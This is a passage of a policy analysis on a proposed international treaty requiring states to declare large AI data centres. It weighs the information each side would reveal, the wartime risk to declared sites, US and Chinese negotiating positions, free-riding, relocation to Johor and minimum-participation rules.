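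With a high threshold, though, inspectors would not need to choose which sites to visit. An inspectorate that made 169 visits a year, as the OPCW did in 2015, could visit all 99 sites in Epoch AI's latest census and return to most of them. States would have reason to argue over the choice of sites only if the treaty also covered thousands of small clusters.

### What a rival would learn

What a government gives away by filing a declaration depends on how much the other side already knew, so two governments could file declarations of the same length and reveal very different amounts of new information.

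Outsiders, including China, can work out quite well what a large American site contains from permits and company statements. Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, published the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report, and Elon Musk has posted details of the Colossus sites. Permit applications often show how many buildings a company plans, including those it has not yet built.

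At Horinger, by contrast, the researchers had to rely on satellite images and a local government notice, and this autumn they cut their capacity estimate by almost a third. Epoch AI also mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings. A declaration of the chips at Horinger, updated every 90 days, would replace most of that guesswork.

By a rough calculation, a complete register would show the locations of about 40% of American capacity and 88% of Chinese capacity that are not in the census. The three known Chinese sites hold about 236,000 H100e, or 12% of what China had at the end of 2025. American sites make up about 93% of the capacity in the census, which covers about 46% of the world's. The census therefore includes around 60% of American capacity, though the true share could be as low as 40% or close to 100%. In absolute terms, the United States would reveal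 about three times as much capacity as China, because its total is so much larger.

A Chinese register would also expose information that has no real American equivalent. American officials could use the chip types, quantities and serial numbers in a register like MIRI's to estimate how many AI chips Huawei had produced. They would also see the smuggled Nvidia chips, which may be a third of China's capacity, and the serial numbers could help them trace the sellers. China would therefore have a strong reason to leave the smuggled chips out.

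The main objection is that the most valuable details are secret in both countries. Permits don't normally show how many chips are in a building or what they are doing, so Epoch AI has to estimate the contents of most American sites too. Where it could check its cooling model against other evidence, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. An exact inventory of an American campus would therefore give Beijing new information too, and about the most advanced machines in the world. The MIRI register also covers how the chips are connected, which could show how the leading companies build their training networks.

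The objection holds for what is inside the buildings, but much less for where they are. A declaration limited to location, operator and total capacity would probably harm China more than the United States. Each further detail about the hardware would increase the harm to the United States, and declaring workloads would do serious harm to both. American intelligence agencies may already know about many of the unlisted Chinese sites, in which case China would lose less than it appears from public data. But Chinese officials can't be sure how much those agencies know, so they would probably still treat the declaration as a real concession.

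### Declared sites in wartime

In 2026, Iranian drones hit American data centres in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran. More than six months later, an Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for Stargate UAE.

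*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on restoring data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. In July, Iran had claimed that it hit Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026).

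Iran found these sites even though no treaty had required anyone to declare them. Commercial directories list thousands of data centres. Data Center Map now shows addresses and coordinates in some countries only to subscribers because of the situation in the Middle East, according to a notice on its *Stargate UAE* page. That may deter a casual reader, but a hostile government can buy a subscription or a satellite image.

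Declaring a large, well-known campus adds little to the danger of attack. The danger increases more when a state declares a site that is on no public list, such as the underground ones that planners in the UAE are reportedly considering. A register of chips could also help an enemy with few missiles choose a target, because it would show which of ten similar buildings holds most of the computing power.

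The parties could keep the register secret, but that might not protect the hosts. The EU publishes only totals and averages for each member state, as Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) explains. But if a country has only one site, the total is that site's figure, and in September every known host except the United States and China had only one. Confidential documents also leak. The IAEA marked its 2018 report, which includes inspection figures for each country, for restricted distribution, but it is now on a public law blog. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both receive every register in full, so a host that feared either of them would be giving a list of its sites to a possible attacker.

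Another danger is that declared sites may be attacked, which can disrupt inspections. Iran was among the most heavily inspected countries in 2018, but its nuclear facilities still came under military attack in June 2025. Afterwards the IAEA (2025) had to ask Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for new design information on the damaged sites. The head of the IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but had not resumed full inspections. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) said that required reports on uranium stocks were more than five months overdue. An attack on declared AI sites could also disrupt inspections, and the other parties would then lose track of the surviving chips just when they most wanted to know where the chips were.

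### Setting a baseline for later limits

A first declaration also gives the parties a number they can use to set a limit. Nuclear inspections work from such a baseline. Each state without nuclear weapons files an initial report on its material, the IAEA verifies it, and later reports update the inventory. The state then has to account for any discrepancy.

If the parties to an AI treaty later froze computing capacity at the declared level, the United States would keep about seven times as much as China. If they halved every state's capacity, the United States would give up 36% of the world's total and China 5%. The number of sites would not affect either result.

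For a smaller host, the date of its first declaration could matter more than the size of its clusters. Portugal's only known site is due to grow about seventeenfold when its second building opens in September 2027. A freeze based on a declaration a month earlier would limit the country to the site's size before the expansion. Any government with a large project under way would therefore have a reason to delay its first declaration or speed up construction.

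The prospect of a limit could also distort the figures. A state that expected a freeze or a percentage cut would gain by overstating its capacity, for example by counting chips that no longer worked, while one that expected the treaty to charge or inspect it according to capacity would gain by understating it. The parties could agree not to use first declarations to set later limits, but they would find it hard to ignore the figures when negotiating those limits.

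## How the imbalance affects negotiating positions

The United States hosts about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. One prediction is that it would resist a facility-based treaty, because most of the declarations, inspections and later cuts would fall on it. The opposite prediction is that the United States would favour declarations and China would resist them, because they would reveal China's capacity, which is harder to see, and could help preserve the American lead.

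Both predictions are inferences, and the evidence on them comes from older arms talks and from what governments said and did about AI in 2026. So far the United States has behaved more as the burden prediction implies, though its stated reasons concern regulation in general, not its data centres. China's conduct in nuclear talks fits the advantage prediction, but its conduct on AI provides little evidence either way.

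### Why a state might refuse inspection

The advantage prediction is based on a theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019). Two states could both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet states seldom make such agreements. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating may also see how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. They think this is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by giving the other side enough access to check.

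In their model, state B could develop a new weapon and state A watches for it. B keeps to a deal only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- λ is the chance that one period of effort produces the weapon
- τ is the chance that A detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded
- S is the value that the deal creates, compared with its collapse
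- G is what B would gain by having the weapon, compared with its position after a collapse
- k is the cost of the effort
- δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period.

With the made-up values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 12 and k = 0.2, B would keep to the deal only if A had at least a 44% chance of detecting an attempt in each period.

If A can check B's compliance with satellites and spies, the deal needs no inspections. Otherwise B has to let A inspect, but what A learns must not help A so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. This limits how much access B can safely give. If A needs more access than that, the two can't reach a deal, however much money it would save them.

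Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of inspections as negligible next to the cost of arming and war. AI inspections would also be cheap compared with the data centres, so the burden prediction is weak if the burden means paperwork and visits, and stronger if it means exposure or a later limit.

Inspections would probably be more dangerous for closed states, where the government controls the press and the military owns the sites, because inspectors would learn much more by accident than in open ones. China is more closed than the United States, though its known AI sites belong to companies such as Huawei and Alibaba rather than the military.

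A state may also resist inspections because it is weak. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed stocks of war material so low that France would have stopped relying on its promise of protection. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger likewise expects monitoring to be harder to combine with security when forces are small. This makes sense for computing too, because an enemy who knew the locations could destroy three large clusters much more easily than sixty.

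But strong states have also refused inspection. In the same interwar talks, the United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see too much stealth and radar technology. The two sides narrowed the inspections before reaching the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. To monitor missile production, the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a plant was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

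According to the theory, resistance should come from whichever state loses more by being inspected. That isn't always the weaker state, and it could be a leader with valuable secrets. An American negotiator might well propose full inspection of AI sites and then hear from OpenAI and Google that they couldn't accept it.

What the parties want to limit also matters. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked without inspections because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. Limits on air forces failed because a factory for civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma facing states, which want to restrain military competition without giving up a technology's civilian uses.

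A gigawatt campus is hard to hide, so a treaty that only required states to declare their largest sites would need little inspection access, and neither side would have much reason to refuse. Inspectors would need much more access to verify a limit on what the chips do, because the same hardware can do civilian or military work. They would also need much more access if the treaty set a threshold of 16 H100 equivalents.

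### Whether a freeze would suit the leader

Declarations can reveal a rival's capacity, but locking in a lead requires limits. The United States might want only declarations or only limits.

States do use arms control to gain an edge. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), states negotiate for disarmament, stability or advantage, and the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But a state can seek an advantage by limiting what its rival does better, rather than by freezing its own lead. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Maurer, who emphasised that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. If Washington followed that pattern today, it would seek limits on something China does better, not on computing.

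The American lead also seems to be growing, since the US share of new capacity rose in the first half of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls China's efforts to build its own chips "probably many years behind" in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A government that believes this has little to gain from a freeze, but it would have more to gain if it expected Huawei to catch up.

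The same reasoning applies to Beijing in reverse. Chinese planners might prefer even a freeze at seven to one over no limit at all if they expected to fall further behind, but they would refuse it if they expected to catch up. Each government's position therefore depends on what it privately forecasts about Chinese chips. Public statements are a poor guide to those forecasts, since both governments have reasons to sound confident.

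### The nuclear precedent

China has already faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Brandon Sun. The United States therefore leads China by about eight to one in warheads, which is close to its lead in AI computing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and President Trump wants a replacement that includes China.

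China has consistently rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia on nuclear reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that China has traditionally insisted that both countries make deep cuts before it will negotiate. In November, Trump gave his own version of China's terms on Fox News, saying that China would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000, which he said would be hard for him to do.

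Giving up 2,000 weapons would shrink the United States' arsenal by up to 40% and still leave it about five times the size of China's. A 40% cut in American AI capacity would take it from 72% to 43% of today's world total, still more than four times China's share. It is hard to imagine any American government agreeing if China made the same demand about computing.

China's position may be softening a little, though the evidence is a single omission. Before the three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping released a statement that called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but didn't repeat the condition about deep cuts. The three presidents then promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but agreed to no limits or timetable. On AI, too, China will probably discuss risks with a stronger power long before it accepts limits on itself.

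The comparison with nuclear arsenals is imperfect because a small arsenal can deter a large one. Trump told Fox that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how much computing power is enough, so Beijing may worry more about being behind in computing than in nuclear weapons. That would give it a stronger reason both to reject a freeze and to want American cuts.

The United States has spent years asking China to join a nuclear treaty, but it has tried to hold back Chinese computing with export controls, which require nothing of American data centres.

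### The United States

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", as quoted in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

Anadolu's Turkish report of the same speech, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), describes him as opposing "globalist" regulation instead. The difference matters a bit because "robust" regulation could include strict American laws, while "globalist" regulation means rules from abroad. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) uses the international reading. He would not welcome an international inspectorate for data centres under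 either reading.

American officials had taken this position before. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. These objections are to being governed by an institution, which leaves some room for a bargain between two governments. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

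The administration has also tried to organise other countries into a group without China. In August 2026, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) described a leaked State Department draft letter that Reuters had seen. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, but it quotes Reuters at length. The letter was for the 35 signatories of an American "AI Opportunity Statement" from June. It describes joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The draft doesn't name China, though an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". It was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when the department would send it or whether the text would change first.

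In November the United States and nine other Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a critical commentary in Science and Technology Daily, another Chinese state newspaper, says they proposed closer coordination on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply-chain security.

According to these accounts, neither the letter nor the San Francisco Declaration deals with declaring data centres, so any link to a treaty is an inference. A treaty that gave Beijing a register of sites in allied countries would conflict with the effort to keep those countries in an American group. Export licences already give Washington information about sites in other countries, so the information a treaty could add is about Chinese sites, and in return China would get information about American ones.

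Trump's Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, and the Democrats take over in January 2027, which makes all this harder to predict. A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so it would need support from both parties. Charles Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the summit with Xi and Putin a betrayal of the United States. He wasn't talking about AI, but his reaction suggests that Democrats would be suspicious of any deal Trump made with Beijing. An executive agreement would not need Senate approval, but the next president could easily drop it.

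Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to a summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) is more pessimistic and lists shifting politics in Washington, new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the current détente.

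### China

China's documented demands are about who makes the rules and who gets access to technology. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists its aims as international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. None of those aims would require members to declare their data centres.

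After the San Francisco Declaration, China's Foreign Ministry repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that states shouldn't form exclusive blocs around it. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies had already accused Washington in the *Global Times* of "drawing a digital curtain". Chinese officials would probably object on these grounds to any treaty that the United States and its allies wrote among themselves, even if its terms were neutral.

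China's leaders might find the MIRI draft's Executive Council more attractive, because China would begin with the same status as a country with seven times its capacity. They seem to care about status. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that analysts told Reuters Xi had strengthened his position on the world stage through three summits in 2026, while Trump had gained little.

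Relief from export controls is the obvious concession to offer China in return for its participation. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), an analysis of the May summit by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes preventing new tariffs and controls as one of Beijing's aims.

The value to China of relief from export controls is less clear. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say that further curbs will only make the country more self-sufficient. They would have reason to say so whether or not it were true, and the scale of smuggling suggests that many Chinese buyers still want American chips. But if demand is falling, the United States has less to offer in negotiations each year.

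Chinese scholars could easily object that a limit on computing would freeze an American lead, since that is China's argument about nuclear weapons. None of the Chinese statements quoted here discusses such a limit, so this objection is an inference from the nuclear case, though a fairly safe one. The complaints in those statements are about exclusion and export controls, and a Fudan University commentary (2026) on the May summit was even optimistic about long-term cooperation on AI.

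China would resist disclosing its computing capacity, though this is also an inference. A declaration would reveal hidden strength if China has more computing than outsiders think, and weakness if it has less, as inspections would have done for Britain. China would probably gain little by proving that it has less than the United States fears, because American companies seem to be building mainly to serve customers and compete with each other. If they were building mainly because of Chinese capacity, such proof might slow them down.

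### The Gulf, Malaysia and Europe

The other host countries have much less computing power. Their governments' actions are a better guide to their negotiating positions than their speeches. In this table, the second column is documented and the last two are inferred.

| Host | Conduct so far | Would probably protect | Would probably ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | accepts American security and reporting conditions in return for chips; reportedly plans to disperse its largest campus | the locations of new sites | help against attack, and a secure supply of chips |
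| Saudi Arabia | accepts similar conditions for its state-backed company Humain | room to grow from a small base | limits that allow for planned capacity |
| Malaysia | told its data centres to comply with American chip rules; requires permits to export advanced American chips | business with both American and Chinese customers | equal treatment of tenants from both countries |
| EU | makes larger data centres report their energy use, but publishes only totals and averages | commercial secrets and plans for larger sites | a share in running the treaty |

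Given the danger from Iran, the Gulf states might accept only a confidential register, and only if the United States credibly promised to help defend the sites. They have the most to lose from an early freeze, because nearly all of their announced capacity has yet to be built.

Malaysia could be better off with a treaty, because it would be a party with rights of its own and not just a country whose data centres follow American rules. But a rule requiring disclosure of users' names could drive away Chinese tenants, in which case Malaysia would gain status but lose business.

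The EU's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which it presumes pose systemic risk. European officials are therefore used to compulsory reporting on models and energy, but not on chips. In 2025 the Commission announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, so Europe would have reason to oppose a cap at today's level.

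None of these hosts would want to choose between Washington and Beijing. Many middle powers are joining every AI initiative on offer, according to a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies cited in *Science and Technology Daily*. A treaty that included both great powers would suit these hosts much better than the choice in the State Department's draft letter.

### States without clusters

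Most countries have no large AI cluster, and at the United Nations they have mainly asked for access to AI and a say in how it is governed. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. That September, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue about governing it.

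China presents its new organisation as an answer to these requests. The Chinese Foreign Ministry has said the proposal reflects the aspirations of the Global South and would help bridge the "AI divide". Qi and Yin report that China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. This is China's description of what other countries want, but 28 governments signed.

A facility-based treaty would give countries without large AI clusters neither chips nor training. It could also exclude them from the negotiations, because two great powers could agree to exchange declarations without anyone else's approval. Their most likely objection is that the treaty would let the leading states manage AI between themselves, much as states without nuclear weapons have complained about those that have them. What these countries have asked for so far does not necessarily show what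 might persuade them to join.

### What the Trump–Xi meetings produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to talk about AI and to keep humans in charge of it, but nothing they announced involves declaring computing sites.

The United States and China agreed in May to launch intergovernmental talks on AI, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The article describes the September talks as the countries' first AI dialogue under Trump. The September summit led to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue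 amid AI tensions*).

The accounts of the November meeting don't quite match. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions. The official Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, is vaguer and doesn't mention an agreement about military AI. In that text, carried in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on "super intelligence".

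*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work. The agreement isn't entirely new, since Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Xinhua text includes any news of the dialogue that was due by November.

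A promise to keep humans involved is easy to make, partly because governments don't have to let inspectors into their data centres. Inspectors there couldn't tell how an army uses a model in the field even if they were admitted. The incident channel is more like declaring a facility, since each government would have to tell the other something it might prefer to hide. If officials used it to report real accidents, that would be modest evidence that they could also exchange facts about sites.

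The two governments have so far kept AI safety separate from their rivalry over chips. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that Trump spoke in Shenzhen days after his government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The summit went ahead regardless, and Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

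A treaty on declared facilities couldn't keep the subjects apart in this way, because a state would have to declare its chips. The next chance to raise such a treaty is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but tariffs will probably take up most of the time because the current trade truce runs out on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

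### How the predictions fare

If the advantage prediction were right, Washington should by now be asking to see Chinese data centres. There is no public sign that it is, although the two presidents met three times in 2026 and had a dialogue on AI where they could have raised the subject. American officials may think they already know enough from intelligence and customs data. They may also have decided that seeing China's sites isn't worth letting China see theirs, which would be a version of the burden prediction.

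Trump says he opposes regulation because it would stifle the industry. The country with the largest industry has the most to lose from rules that slow it down, so his position is closer to the burden prediction than it first appears, even though his argument isn't about sites.

Being ahead doesn't by itself make a state resist limits. The United States has far more nuclear warheads than China and still wants a treaty that covers both. It may be more resistant to limits on computing because it expects to gain a great deal from more computing and little from more warheads. In that case, its resistance could weaken if AI companies ran into diminishing returns or the government came to see further progress as too dangerous.

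China's record on AI does not show which prediction is right. Xi could easily call for safety and human control whether or not he would ever admit inspectors. China has refused nuclear limits for years, but it has not had to refuse to declare its AI facilities, because the United States has not publicly asked it to.

The two predictions differ most clearly on how each government would respond to declarations without limits, which the record doesn't show. The confidential yearly reports in the early stage of MIRI's plan would be a good test. Washington would accept them and Beijing would refuse if the advantage prediction is right, whereas Washington would hesitate if the burden prediction is right, even though the reports restrict nothing. The most likely result is probably that the United States would accept an exchange of locations and total capacity but reject a cap, and that China would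 refuse to report until it knew what cuts or chips it would get in return.

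## Why states with few or no clusters would join or stay out

A state with no large AI cluster would have little or nothing to declare under a facility-based treaty, but whether it joins still matters. If it stays out, companies could build their next clusters there, beyond the reach of inspectors. Some of these states make AI chips or the machines that produce them. Their membership would also make the treaty easier to defend as more than a private deal between the United States and China.

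The states that supply chips and chipmaking machines have the most leverage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processor chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest features. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, share the market for high-bandwidth memory with the American company Micron. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea had no known working site above 10,000 H100e in September, so a treaty limited to large sites might require nothing of them.

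The MIRI draft would involve the suppliers directly. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan is a special problem because most governments don't recognise it as a state. It isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it considers itself bound by the treaty and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this approach for AI.

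Members also have to spend money monitoring states that stay out. In a follow-up post from November 2025, MIRI expects small countries to hesitate to join because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and their intelligence services are small. It proposes that the United States, China and other large economies do most of the early work.

The cost of monitoring could also determine how long a deal lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries. They can sustain the pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats would need less and less time to catch up with the frontier. In one example, the pause holds for 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends that to 25.5 months,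 and halving the monitoring cost extends it to 31.8. The model has no third countries, but each additional place where a rival could hide a cluster would presumably raise the cost of monitoring and shorten the pause.

### Free-riding and self-enforcing treaties

If a treaty makes an AI catastrophe less likely, it protects all states, including those that refuse to sign. States can therefore free-ride, which means enjoying the treaty's benefits without sharing its burdens. No world government can make them sign or stop members from leaving, so the economist Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that members keep because leaving would make them worse off. In his models, such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the problem.

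Economists usually test a treaty for what *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls internal and external stability. A treaty is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

A made-up example shows why stable treaties tend to be small. Suppose that each state that accepts a limit pays a cost of 10 and gives every state in the world, itself included, a benefit of 3. The payoff to each member is then:

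payoff = (3 × number of members) − 10

In a treaty with three members, each would lose 1, so three states wouldn't form one. With four members, each would gain 2. If one of the four left, the other three would abandon the treaty and the state that left would get nothing, so all four stay. A fifth state receives 12 without joining and would get only 5 as a member, so it stays out. The treaty has four members whether the world has ten states or 190.

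If the benefit doubles to 6, two members are enough to make the treaty worthwhile, and a third state does better outside it (12 against 8). The treaty is therefore smaller even though the world has more to gain from cooperation. Barrett reports the same pattern in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. When the gains from cooperation are large, states are also strongly tempted to free-ride. Only harsh penalties can deter them, but such penalties often aren't credible because they would hurt the states that impose them too much.

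Barrett also finds that two states that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain full cooperation by answering cheating with cheating, but that this can fail with three or more states if they can renegotiate. A pact between Washington and Beijing might therefore be easier to sustain than a treaty with 50 members, at least if no third state could undermine it.

Real states differ from one another, unlike those in the example. A country without clusters can easily file a nil declaration, a formal statement that it has nothing to declare, so it has little reason to free-ride on other countries' declarations. It might still stay out from indifference. The more serious free-rider is a country that could attract the clusters others are restricting, because by staying out it would get the investment as well as the treaty's protection. Economists who study climate treaties call this shift of activity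 to outsiders leakage.

### Relocation and the growth of Johor

Relocation means moving clusters to states that the treaty doesn't bind, or building new ones there. Something similar has already happened on a small scale between Singapore and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they use so much land and electricity. In 2020, data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity. The government ended the pause in January 2022 but kept rationing capacity, and its first round of approvals in 2023 allowed only about 80 MW across four projects.

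Johor had about 10 MW of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 the market research firm DC Byte counted well over 1,000 MW, though most of that was planned or under construction, and the count covers data centres of every kind. DayOne Nusajaya is projected to have 584,000 H100e, about 40% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

At least some of this is demand from Singapore. One large Johor operator is itself based there, and Seer and Tseng report that the data centre developed by Malaysia's YTL and China's GDS serves Sea Ltd, a Singaporean company. But most of the growth came after the pause had ended, so other causes must have mattered too:

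- Land and power are cheaper in Johor, and there is more of both.
- Worldwide demand for AI computing took off after 2022.
- American export controls sent Chinese companies looking for computing power abroad.

Seer and Tseng link a surge in chip-related trade through Singapore and Malaysia to those American restrictions. The pause probably led operators to start looking across the strait, while the AI boom and Chinese demand explain much of why Johor became so big. Public data don't show exactly how much each factor contributed.

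When Singapore refused permission to build, operators put new capacity in Johor, but there is little sign that they moved machines already running in Singapore. Relocation under a treaty would likewise happen over several years, as companies chose their next sites. A treaty that only required declarations would give companies much less reason to leave than Singapore's refusal did, since few would abandon a good site in Texas to avoid declaring it. A cap on capacity or a ban on large training runs would be a much stronger reason to go elsewhere.

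A single host state outside the treaty could seriously undermine a ban. If the whole Nusajaya site ran as one cluster at half its chips' peak speed, it could perform 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about half an hour.

The obstacle to relocation is getting the chips. Malaysia needs American licences for the best ones, so the United States could stop a build-up there. China couldn't easily supply enough chips to replace them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Large-scale relocation would therefore need American consent or extensive smuggling.

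### Minimum participation and the power to block

States can protect themselves against joining alone with a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only after enough states, or particular states, have ratified it. For example, the clause could require ratification by states that together host a certain share of the world's AI computing capacity.

The customs-based shares are 72% for the United States, about 10% for China and 18% for all other states. Without the United States, the remaining states add up to 28%, so any required share above that gives the United States a veto. China gets a veto only if the required share is above about 90%, the combined share of all other states.

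| Required share | Smallest groups that could bring the treaty into force | States with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | US alone; or China with others hosting 15% | none |
| 50% | US alone | US |
| 80% | US and China; or US with others hosting 8% | US |
| 85% | US and China with others hosting 3%; or US with others hosting 13% | US |
| 95% | US and China with others hosting 13% | US, China |

The United States and a group of allies could meet a required share of 80% without China. A share of 95% could not be met without China, but it would also require most of the capacity in the Gulf, Europe and Asia, so a few mid-sized hosts acting together could block the treaty. In practice, a rule based on shares therefore can't ensure that China joins unless the treaty also names China.

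The shares are also too uncertain for such a precise rule. China would have a veto at any threshold above 93% if it has 7% of world capacity, but at any threshold above 87% if it has 13%. The best evidence of each state's share would come from the declarations, which no state has to file until the treaty is in force, so the negotiators would first have to agree on a table of estimates.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 used a share rule. To take effect, it had to be ratified by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had about 36%, so the others were eventually able to bring the treaty into force without it. But its absence gave the remaining big emitters more bargaining power. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) recounts that Canada and Japan made their ratification conditional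 on generous credit for "sinks" such as forests, which absorb carbon. These credits increased participation but reduced what the treaty achieved.

### The test ban and the Montreal Protocol

If a treaty takes effect only after certain named states ratify it, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states, and UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists 35 that have ratified. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) puts the total number of parties at 179, but the treaty still isn't in force after 30 years. Of the other nine listed states, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

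Although the nuclear test-ban treaty is not in force, its network of more than 300 monitoring stations has detected all six North Korean tests, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026). On-site inspections, however, can't begin until all 44 states whose ratification is required have ratified. A stalled AI treaty would probably have a similar result. Researchers and intelligence agencies would keep studying satellite images, but nobody would have to declare facilities or admit inspectors.

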